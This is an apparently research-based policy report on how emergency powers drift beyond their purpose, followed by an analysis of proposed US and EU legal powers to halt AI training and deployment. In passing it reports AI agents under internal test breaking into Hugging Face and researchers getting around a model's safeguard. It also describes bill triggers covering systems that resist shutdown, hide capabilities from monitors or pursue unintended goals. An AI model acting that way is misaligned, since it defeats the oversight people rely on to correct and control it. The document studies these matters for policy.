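The expiry and gain columns explain more together than separately. For eight powers, the government stood to gain money or bargaining power and faced no deadline controlled by someone else. Six of those powers drifted a long way, and the other two, IEEPA sanctions and Section 232, drifted moderately. Section 122 and the British freezing orders also offered a gain, but they had outside deadlines and drifted little.

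The evidence about gain is partly circular. Chip licences bring in money only because officials found a way to charge for them, so the gain is partly a result of the drift. The deadlines are better evidence because legislatures wrote nearly all of them before anyone used the powers. None of the six powers whose orders had an outside deadline drifted far. Reactor shutdowns and aircraft groundings had no deadline and still stayed close to their purpose, perhaps because the regulators had little to gain from prolonging them.

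### Six ways a power widens

Open-ended triggers are the most familiar explanation for drift, but they account for only some of it. Loose wording let presidents treat a trade deficit as an emergency and imported sofas as a security threat. Yet no president has used Section 706 against the internet, although its trigger is one of the loosest in the table. The military construction power has detailed conditions, and a president still used it for the border wall.

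Many powers also continue by default. The Korean emergency lasted for decades because nobody had to renew it, and an IEEPA emergency needs only a yearly notice to continue. France is an exception, because its parliament voted for every extension. The second Iran emergency and the first grid emergency are also exceptions, because they apparently lapsed.

Officials often build precedent in small steps, as they did with TWEA, Section 232 tariffs on steel products and the cyber emergency that later covered cloud computing. But the border wall, the IEEPA tariffs, the June 2026 order and South Korea's martial law were sudden jumps. An old precedent also doesn't always protect a later action, since the 2025 tariffs failed in court despite *Yoshida*.

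When one law constrains them, governments tend to look for another. President Trump went from IEEPA to Section 122 to Section 301, and British ministers chose a public health law over the Civil Contingencies Act. *This time is different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) looked for a similar habit during the pandemic. It compared the 99 governments that had declared a state of emergency by 10 May 2020 with the rest, and scored each constitution from 0 to 2 on how freely leaders could rule by decree. It found that many governments used decrees instead of declaring an emergency. Argentina's president issued about 50 emergency decrees without declaring a state of emergency. The TikTok ban is an exception to this pattern of switching laws, because the Berman amendment sent the dispute back to Congress.

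It also matters whether a power benefits those who use it, though the benefit need not be money. Section 215 gave intelligence agencies information, and President Yoon wanted control over a hostile parliament. Section 122 is an exception, because it raised money but did not drift far.

Finally, courts often rule after a measure has had its effect, as they did with the border wall, Canada's convoy emergency and Joël Domenjoud's house arrest, though judges stopped the TikTok ban before it began. *SEC v. Sloan* came too late to stop the suspensions in that case, but it ended the practice of reissuing them.

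### Higgs's ratchet and the reply to it

In his 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*, the economist Robert Higgs set out the best-known theory of why emergency government outlasts emergencies. *Wake Up to the Law of the Ratchet* (Hanke and Higgs, 2001) summarises it. According to the theory, wars and depressions lead governments to pass laws, create agencies and enlarge budgets. Many of these changes become permanent, so each crisis lifts the long-run trend in government's size and scope.

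Hall and Yonk (2025), in *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect*, defend the theory with figures on American government. Federal employment rose from 1.9 million in January 1950 to 3 million in June 2024, but the population more than doubled, so there were fewer federal employees per person. The *Federal Register*, which publishes federal rules, grew from about 9,500 pages in 1950 to 90,402 in 2023. This fits the theory better, though the page count alone cannot show that crises caused the growth. In History News Network's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* (2008), Higgs complained that other economists dismissed emergencies as temporary outliers around a long-run trend.

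The ratchet explains the origin of many of these powers. War, a banking panic and the September 11 attacks led to TWEA, its 1933 amendment, Section 215 and the British freezing power. The ratchet fits France even better, since several emergency powers there became ordinary law. According to *Permanent Emergency*, France's highest administrative court had called for the strictest scrutiny of such measures, but judges applied a weaker standard to nearly half of them.

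The theory is less useful for explaining when a power drifts. Congress wrote IEEPA to narrow TWEA, and the biggest expansions of IEEPA and Section 232 came decades after enactment, without a new war or depression. Section 215 expired completely, which is hard to reconcile with a simple ratchet.

Hall and Yonk also describe a two-country version by Yonk and Alec Stamm, in which each government's expansion counts as a crisis for the other and neither gets much chance to scale back. American export controls and Chinese limits on rare earths looked like this until the Busan truce, when both governments suspended some of their measures.

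Posner and Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating Emergencies*, think believers in the ratchet have asserted it more than shown it. They were defending judges who defer to the executive in a crisis, so their main concern was constitutional law. They object that the theory has no mechanism that lets executive power rise but not fall, and that it relies on implausible assumptions about the rationality of people who agree to emergency changes. They think long-term changes in technology and population better explain the growth of executive power, and that believers in the ratchet overlook opposite trends, such as the growth of individual rights.

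The president's veto has been such a mechanism for American emergency statutes since *Chadha*. It does not depend on legislators being foolish, because those who passed the National Emergencies Act, before *Chadha*, had included a way around the veto. The objection is stronger for Britain, France and Canada, where no president can veto a repeal.

Vermeule (2008) adds that executives usually gain power in an emergency, and that the real question is whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them. A high drift rating doesn't show that they did. For example, the EU's freeze on Russian assets went well beyond what Article 122 seems to be for, but it may still have been wise.

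### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, agrees that emergency measures tend to outlast the need for them, and proposes a voting rule to prevent it. The longer an emergency lasts, the more votes it needs:

1. The executive may act alone for a week, or for two weeks at most if the legislature is not in session.
2. A simple majority can then continue the emergency for two or three months.
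3. The next two months need 60% of the vote.
4. The two months after that need 70%.
5. Any further extension needs 80%.

Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, was thinking of terrorist attacks and mass detention. He expects legislators to support the first vote, when the public is frightened, and to find later votes easier to oppose because they have already shown they take the threat seriously. A president who will soon need the opposition's votes also has a reason to use his powers carefully. Israel shows why Ackerman does not trust a simple majority. Its emergency declarations last at most a year, but parliament can renew them by simple majority, and the country has been in a state of emergency since it was founded.

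Under Ackerman's rule, extending the emergency behind the global tariffs of April 2025 would have required 60% support by mid-July at the latest. The Senate had split 49–49 on that emergency in April, and the same vote on an extension would have ended the tariffs at least seven months before the Supreme Court ruled against them. Canada's convoy emergency won 55% in the House of Commons, enough for the first extension but not the second. The rule would have been less of a constraint in France at first, because 99% of the votes cast in the National Assembly supported the first extension. Ackerman concedes that no legal structure will protect civil liberties if attacks become too frequent.

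The last step, an 80% requirement, would be drastic for long-running sanctions. At present 34 senators can keep the Iran emergency going, but under that requirement 21 could end it or demand something unrelated in return for continuing it. Ackerman did not design the rule for sanctions, and a programme that needs to last for decades could have its own statute, as the controls on investment in China now do.

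### What the cross-country studies found

Bjørnskov and Voigt test how the emergency provisions in national constitutions affect governments. Their index of these provisions averages six scores between 0 and 1. Three measure how easy it is to declare an emergency: who declares it, who must approve it and how many grounds the constitution lists. The other three measure the powers the government gains, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, or seizing property and censoring the media. According to Voigt's *Contracting for Catastrophe*, the average index rose from 0.23 in 1950 to almost 0.35 in 2011.

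*Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) found that governments declare more emergencies over natural disasters where declaring is easier, but found no such effect for political turmoil. The South Korean case fits the finding on political turmoil, since the constitution's conditions did not deter Yoon.

In *Emergencies*, the two economists studied deaths in natural disasters, using up to 1,511 yearly observations from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. Their regressions controlled for the number of people affected, national income, type of government and other factors. More people died where the constitution gave the government more to gain. The coefficient was 0.807 on the logarithm of deaths, so a country scoring 0.1 higher on the gains index would have about 8% more deaths:

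- e^(0.807 × 0.1) ≈ 1.084.

The paper interprets this as a causal effect and suggests that governments misuse the extra powers. But the effect did not differ significantly between governments that had declared an emergency and those that had not, so it is hard to be sure that using the powers caused the deaths. Constitutions with generous emergency powers may instead be more common in countries with worse governments, in ways the controls did not capture.

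Two other studies come closer to measuring drift. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 declarations and classed 115 (13%) as unlawful because the government declared the emergency improperly, broke the constitution's limits or let the emergency run too long. Autocracies were more likely than democracies to do this. Among the 97 emergencies over domestic events, the risk was higher in countries whose constitutions listed more grounds for declaring an emergency. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that democracies were more likely to break the rules during the pandemic, but more permissive provisions were again associated with a higher risk.

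*Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) is the most direct test of the ratchet. It measures how quickly countries regained their earlier civil liberties and institutional quality after 850 emergencies. A fair share recovered very quickly, so the ratchet is far from universal. Recovery took longer where the constitution gave the executive more emergency power, which fits the pattern of gains in the table.

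Emergencies may also damage democracy more broadly. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found them 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Part of this link may exist because leaders who already want to weaken democracy have good reason to declare an emergency.

These studies bear on the American powers only by analogy. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) explain in *Introduction* that their book leaves out ordinary statutes because governments can change them quickly, which means the statutes do not really bind anyone. All 13 American rows in the table rest on statutes. But Congress has found it very hard to narrow some of them, so the distinction may matter less in the United States than Bjørnskov and Voigt assume.

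### How far the comparison can go

The table cannot show how often emergency powers drift. Nineteen rows are too few for statistics, and some of them overlap. IEEPA and the export control law each appear twice, and IEEPA grew out of TWEA. Most of the powers are in the table because they became famous, and it includes almost none of the many American powers that nobody seems to have used.

Four of the eight cases of large drift come from President Trump's two terms. Congress did not widen Section 232 before the 2018 steel tariffs or IEEPA before the 2025 tariffs, so the wording of those laws cannot explain why their use suddenly grew. A president with different aims is a better explanation, though the wording still determined what he could attempt.

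A law's design is also hard to separate from its setting. Several features could explain the restraint of the nuclear and aviation regulators, including their narrow jobs and technical staff, and no regulator in the table has only one of these features.

Cases where little changed except the law are more informative. When President Trump moved from IEEPA to Section 122 in February 2026, he still wanted tariffs on most of the world, but he stayed within Section 122's limits on rate and duration, which IEEPA did not have.

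## Proposed legal powers to stop AI systems and training runs

In early December 2026, no federal law expressly let the US government stop a training run. Several bills would change that, but all were still in committee, and any that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse. The European Union already has the power to take AI models off the market, but that power does not cover training.

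| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Can it stop training? | Can it stop deployment? | How long can a stop last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | In a House committee | Not named | Yes | No limit |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | In two House committees, rewrite under way | Yes | Yes | 45 days, then 90 days at a time |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | In one committee in each house | Yes | Yes, for unreleased models | Until a new department is ready |
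| American AI Security Act | In two House committees | No | Yes, before release | Up to 60 days of review, then until the developer makes the changes |
| California's recommendations | No bill yet | In part | Yes | Not yet specified |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | In force, enforceable since August 2026 | No | Yes | No limit |

### Training, internal use and deployment

Training a large model takes weeks or months in a data centre and produces the model's weights. Deployment means offering the finished model to other people. After training and before deployment, a company often uses the model internally, for instance to write code or help build its successor.

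An order to stop deploying a model is easier to apply than an order to stop training one. Officials can point to what the model has done, outsiders can see whether the service is down, and the company can switch it back on later, as Anthropic did with Fable on 1 July. Officials who want to justify stopping a training run have to predict what an unfinished model will be able to do. They also need inspectors or data from the company to know whether it has obeyed. Developers can pause a run without much technical difficulty because they regularly save copies of the model and can resume from one. But expensive chips sit idle during the pause while competitors continue training.

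The main argument for extending these powers beyond deployed systems is that some dangers arise before a model goes on sale. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. Thieves can also steal a model's weights before release, and a developer that publishes its weights cannot get them back. A power to shut down a commercial service would not cover internal testing or theft before release, and it would come too late once the weights had been published.

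The boundary is blurry because developers keep training their models after release, both to fix flaws and to add abilities. A ban on training can therefore prevent developers from fixing flaws.

### Two executive orders that stopped short of halting anything

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from industry, to find out about large training runs. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department if they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the data was mainly biological sequences. They also had to describe how they protected the model's weights and hand over their safety test results. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order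 on 20 January 2025.

The order stretched an old statute only mildly to cover a new subject, because the statute gives broad power to gather information and reporting burdens a company much less than halting. The order also needed only one president's signature, so his successor could revoke it in a day.

Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government before release. Classified tests of hacking ability determine which models qualify, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* reports that an earlier draft, which officials expected Trump to sign on 21 May, would have given the government up to 90 days with a model instead of 30.

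The June executive order ruled out mandatory licensing only under its own terms. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export-control law to require a licence for Fable and Mythos, so the two measures did not conflict legally. To prevent this, Congress would have to pass a statute barring officials from using export-control law to impose such licences.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to be able to shut down their systems, cut off users and halt inference (running a model to answer requests). It would also let the secretary of homeland security order them to take these steps.

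The bill covers a company only if it meets two tests. Its AI system must have taken more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue test could leave out a model in its first months on sale. Fable, for example, came out in June 2026 and earned nothing in 2025. The secretary could fix this, because the bill requires him to update both definitions by rule every year. It lists factors for him to consider but does not limit how far he may move from the original numbers.

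The secretary could issue an order once he determined, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- the system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
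- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

Only the second kind requires any harm. The fourth could cover a catastrophe in progress, but arguably also a coding assistant that switches off a safety check its user had told it to leave on. The main protection against overreaction is that the order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". The bill encourages milder steps, such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability or going back to an earlier version. It does not require the secretary to show the company his evidence or give written reasons before he acts. He must report to Congress on the incident and the order, but the bill sets no deadline.

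The bill sets no maximum duration for an order, does not say when the secretary must lift it, and puts no expiry date on the power to issue one. The company has 48 hours to ask him to reconsider. He has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Neither step suspends the order. Defying it could cost up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations.

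The bill mentions inference, user access and shutdown, but not training. Its list of possible orders is not exhaustive, so a secretary might try to stop a company from retraining a model already on sale. It would be much harder to apply the bill to a new model still in training, because the company does not yet offer it to anyone.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), cited the break-in and the Anthropic order, for which Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law". It claimed the bill addressed both problems.

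The bill's text fits neither case well. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reports that the bill excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers only systems that companies offer to others. The break-in began during an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released. Homeland Security could argue that an attack on a real company is no longer part of a test, but it would still have to explain how the bill covers an unreleased model. In Anthropic's case, researchers got around a safeguard and the model then did what they asked, which does not clearly match any of the four incidents.

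Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates makes the more basic objection that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being turned off, and he would rather require companies to monitor them, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026). If he is right, companies would have to do little for now to meet a duty to maintain an off switch. Supporters want the duty in place before anyone needs it, and a company that has never tested a shutdown may not know what else would fail when it switches off a widely used model.

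### The FRONTIER Act

Of these bills, only the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out an emergency power over training in detail. Its lead sponsors are Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model. An order could cover the whole activity or only some users, purposes or channels of access.

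The power covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) gives the same threshold. Additional training after the original run counts towards the total. The emergency power has no minimum revenue, so a small laboratory with enough computing power could also receive an order. Commerce officials may raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, so they have less room to expand their own authority than Homeland Security would have under the AI Kill Switch Act.

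The procedure has several stages:

1. The secretary gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless he explains in writing that the danger leaves no time.
2. On a preliminary determination of risk, he issues a provisional order that lasts at most 45 days. He may not issue another over the same activity unless the facts are materially different.
3. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The secretary must hold it and reach a decision within 30 days of the request. He has to hand over the information he relied on and show that adequate evidence supports the order.
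4. He can then issue a final order for up to 90 days, with a written finding that states the facts and his reasons. If his department has published methods for assessing such risks, he must apply them.
5. He may renew the final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but every renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that point.

If the secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March and the developer requests a hearing on 5 March, the secretary must decide by 4 April. A final order issued that day would run until 3 July unless he renewed it. To keep a training run stopped for 384 days, the time between the first IEEPA tariff order and the Supreme Court's ruling, he would have to renew the final order three times.

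The developer can also apply for early release, and the secretary has 14 days to respond. He must lift an order once the criteria he wrote into it are met or the activity would no longer pose an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress receives a copy of each order within three days but does not vote on it. Violators could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day and, for wilful violations, up to ten years in prison.

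The ban on repeating a provisional order follows the same logic as *SEC v. Sloan*, and the requirement of fresh findings is much stricter than the yearly notice that continues an IEEPA emergency. But the secretary reviews his own decisions at every stage before a case reaches court. He decides the outcome of the hearing and may choose the officer who runs it.

The bill also bars courts from reviewing a provisional order, except on constitutional claims, until the secretary has issued a final one. If he lifts the provisional order or lets it lapse before then, courts can hear only constitutional claims against it. The June order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, and an equally short order under this bill could end without a court ever being able to review it on other grounds. Once there is a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington. The court must set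 a timetable within ten days, but it can overturn the order only if it is unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion.

The trigger is an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a biological, nuclear, cyber or similar weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

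Those conditions are fairly specific, but "imminent" is a much weaker limit than it first appears, because the bill defines it to mean a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. The risk has to exist now or soon, but the harm could apparently be years away. Officials would probably need that flexibility to stop a training run at all, since an unfinished model rarely poses an immediate threat to life.

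The bill's most unusual provision makes this section the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, may restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law can authorize such a restriction only if it refers to the section. This writes authority-matching into the statute, and a developer could sue to block an order that bypassed the section. But the limit applies only when the government's reason is an imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick justified the June order by the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, and a future secretary could argue that the limit does not cover that reason.

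Neither the emergency power nor the rest of the bill has an expiry date. Trahan published an outline of a new version on 19 November, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would let states keep stricter laws and require companies to disclose recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. She had not released the text by 26 November, so the exact wording of the emergency power is available only in the July version.

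### A pause by law, or a review before release

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause AI training by law, without requiring an official to find a danger first. Bernie Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September, and Greg Casar introduced it in the House a day later.

According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about twice that amount. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, and companies could not deploy unreleased ones. As described, the bill would prevent developers from retraining a covered model to fix a dangerous flaw, unless it makes an exception.

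The pause would end when the new department was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules, so the executive would largely control the length of a pause that Congress had started. A president who opposed the new department could prolong the pause by failing to staff it, and one who disliked the pause could rush out weak rules to end it sooner. The bill could remove much of this problem by setting a fixed end date that only Congress could extend.

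A separate ban on superintelligence would be permanent. The bill, which Sanders and Casar summarize in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that match or exceed human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers systems able to disempower humanity. The first definition is loose enough that a company might wonder whether models already on sale meet it. Penalties include up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

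The American AI Security Act is milder and would not restrict training. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before releasing it or deploying it after a substantial change. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before deployment.

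If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model. This default would prevent officials from blocking a release by doing nothing. But an understaffed agency could also let a dangerous model through, so the review would work only if Congress paid for enough skilled staff.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that the bill would include emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The outline does not say what evidence would meet that standard. An older Senate bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, includes a sunset, which the newer stop powers lack. According to PolicyRisk, it would create a testing programme at the Energy Department that would end after seven years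 unless Congress renewed it.

### California and the European Union

On 18 November 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended that the state set safety standards for AI and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. His recommendations include powers to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement. The cap would reach further into development than most of the federal proposals, because it targets how a company builds its next model. Newsom was about to leave office, and the governor-elect has said he will work with the legislature on the recommendations from January. No bill yet specifies who would decide, on what evidence and for how long.

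The July version of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas of independent audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Much of California's testing plan falls within those areas. Emergency shutdown does not, and the exclusivity clause binds only federal officials, so a state shutdown power might survive even if the testing rules did not.

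Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to restrict the availability of a general-purpose AI model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission has been able to use this power since 2 August 2026. A company that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts.

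Under the article, the Commission can demand safety measures short of withdrawal only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. To restrict or withdraw the model, it needs only to consider the step "necessary and appropriate", although general EU law also requires its measures to be proportionate. Before acting, it may open a dialogue with the company, and if the company offers commitments, the Commission can make them legally binding. The article sets no maximum duration for the Commission's measures.

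The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. So the Commission could use Article 93 to keep a model away from European customers, but not to halt the training run that produced it.

### The president, Congress and the laboratories

President Trump publicly opposes regulation. In September he called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Before the midterm elections he said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority, though he was speaking about Democratic legislation in general. But his administration shut off two models in June, and in September he announced plans for an AI Force and an AI czar, as ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence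 Act* notes. He may not veto every bill that creates a stop power. The FRONTIER Act would give his own commerce secretary clear authority, though it would also remove some freedom to use other laws.

Democrats will control both houses from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. To override a veto, they would need at least 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Several of the bills have bipartisan sponsors, so some Republican support is likely, but probably not that many Republicans would vote for a pause on training. In September the Senate blocked even the AI Emergency Button Act, a bill by the Louisiana Republican John Kennedy that would have required developers to give humans a way to shut down their systems.

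The outgoing House has shown little urgency. Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that AI legislation could not be rushed, although ten members from both parties asked House leaders that month to speed up oversight bills. Lieu wants his bill passed before the session ends. House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, on 18 November, so he will be better placed to push the bill next year if it lapses. Democrats disagree on how far to go. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause on advanced AI development on the first day of the new Congress, while Gottheimer has emphasised testing before release. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees.

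Of the heads of the AI laboratories, Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called for the most outside control. In June he proposed mandatory third-party testing, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). On 12 September he urged the industry to develop new capabilities more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him, and Altman also promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees.

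A company that slows down voluntarily controls the timing and can resume if a competitor does not follow. It would lose that control under a government order to stop. Altman had already objected in June when the government wanted to choose which customers received GPT-5.6. But a company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down also has a reason to support a legal power, because a law would bind competitors that never agreed to slow down.

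## How a power to stop AI training could be widened

The AI Kill Switch Act, a U.S. House bill, is one of the federal bills pending in late 2026 that would be easiest to widen. Orders under it would have no time limit, and the homeland security secretary would redefine every year whom it covers. The bill is not yet law, so the best evidence of how officials would use it is how they have used other powers.

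### The AI Kill Switch Act, route by route

In the table, "supported" means that a government has taken a similar step with another power. "Conjecture" means that there is no close precedent.

| Route | Possible step | Closest past case | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A halt over economic harm alone | Section 232 tariffs on furniture | Supported, and partly in the bill already |
| Trigger | A halt over political harm | The 2025 tariffs on Brazil | Mostly conjecture |
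| Targets | Smaller companies and individual users | IEEPA sanctions on individuals | Supported |
| Targets | Models still in training | The June 2026 reading of "export" | Supported only by analogy |
| Instruments | Conditions on future models | Anthropic's commitments of June 2026 | Supported |
| Instruments | A share of revenue for an exemption | Nvidia's H20 sales to China | Supported for chips, conjecture for models |
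| Duration | A halt that lasts for years | The Korean emergency | Supported |
| Bargaining | A halt traded for a foreign concession | ZTE and the affiliates rule | Conjecture for an American company |

The trigger for economic harm is already broad. If a trading system lost its customers $100 million through behaviour its developer did not intend, the secretary could act even though nobody was in physical danger. Another trigger is interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down, and the bill does not say that the system itself must do the interfering. The sponsors were presumably thinking of a model that resists shutdown, but an official could apply the same words to a company that is slow to comply.

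Political harm is harder to fit within the text. An official would have to argue, for example, that a chatbot that gave hostile answers about a candidate was pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. But legislators may add such harms themselves. The AI Risk Evaluation Act, the Senate bill for a federal testing programme, defines "adverse AI incidents" to include serious erosion of civil liberties and competition as well as loss of control, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A power to stop training that used this definition could be applied in an antitrust dispute.

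The secretary could add targets when he updates the definitions each year, and he may consider any factor he "determines relevant". He could lower or drop the $500 million revenue test. The bill's one fixed exemption covers organisations that run or offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

An emergency order could also single out customers. Companies would have to be able to suspend any account or pattern of use that the secretary identifies as likely to break the law or the company's terms of service, and an order could require them to do so. The secretary could act only after a covered incident, and the response would have to be proportionate, but the order could name particular users, much as the Treasury names individuals under IEEPA.

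The bill would be harder to apply to a model still in training. The secretary could rewrite the definition of a covered system, or rely on the mention of "compute allocation" among the milder measures the bill suggests. A court might well object, since the bill is about systems that companies already offer to others. But the Commerce Department issued the June 2026 order despite its own advice on remote use.

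The bill does not forbid payments. After *Learning Resources*, the secretary could hardly impose a charge outright, so he would be more likely to accept an offer. A company losing millions of dollars a day has good reason to make one. Other bills would give the government a more direct financial interest. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would let the government seize intellectual property and assets connected with violations, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The AI Risk Evaluation Act, according to the text on Congress.wiki, calls for options that include "potential nationalization". Such measures would not be function creep if Congress voted for them, but they would give the government a reason to find violations, because it could end up owning the model.

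A halt under the AI Kill Switch Act would not need renewing. The FRONTIER Act would require new findings every 90 days, which is a better check. But the commerce secretary would make those findings, and his department's record under Section 232 suggests that this requirement may not restrain him much.

A president could also use a halt to bargain with another government. If the United States stopped its largest training runs in return for China stopping its own, the halt would serve its purpose. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that countries will agree to lasting restraint only if they can verify that their rivals are complying. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that favours an eventual halt. Halting training in exchange for rare earths would be drift. Presidents have bargained with restrictions on Chinese companies, but none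 has offered to hold back an American AI laboratory in trade talks. A president might more easily lift a justified halt as part of a deal, as happened with the affiliates rule, which would make the power too weak rather than too wide.

### Why a training compute threshold has to move

A computing threshold may need lowering even if every official behaves perfectly, because developers keep finding better algorithms and data that reduce the computing needed for a given capability. If that amount falls by a factor of *r* each year, a capability that once took *C* operations takes *C* / *r*^*t* after *t* years.

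Researchers disagree widely about *r*. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a figure of about 3. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about 6. They combined scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on one scale of capability, then used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with training compute alone. Leading models had improved by a further 0.297 points a year that extra compute did not explain. Dividing by 0.168, the average effect of compute in the Llama families, gives the yearly saving:

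- e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

The result depends heavily on the model family. Llama 2 alone gives 4, and Llama 3.1 gives 20. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from a research institute that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the most economical models to reach each level of capability.

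The table applies four of these rates to a capability that takes 10^25 operations today. The last column assumes that 16 Nvidia H100 chips need about a week to perform 10^22 operations, an estimate from the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

| Yearly fall | Operations needed after four years | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
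| Twofold | 10^25 / 16 ≈ 6 × 10^23 | About 14 months |
| Threefold | 10^25 / 81 ≈ 1.2 × 10^23 | About 12 weeks |
| Sixfold | 10^25 / 1,296 ≈ 8 × 10^21 | Between five and six days |
| Tenfold | 10^25 / 10,000 = 10^21 | About 17 hours |

Today the same 16 chips would need about 19 years. A law that kept its threshold at 10^25 would therefore miss more and more systems as capable as the ones it was meant to cover. If Congress or an official lowered the threshold to 8 × 10^21, the law would apply to small companies and university groups. That is below the 10^22 at which the draft treaty starts monitoring, a level chosen partly so that hobbyists do not exceed it by accident.

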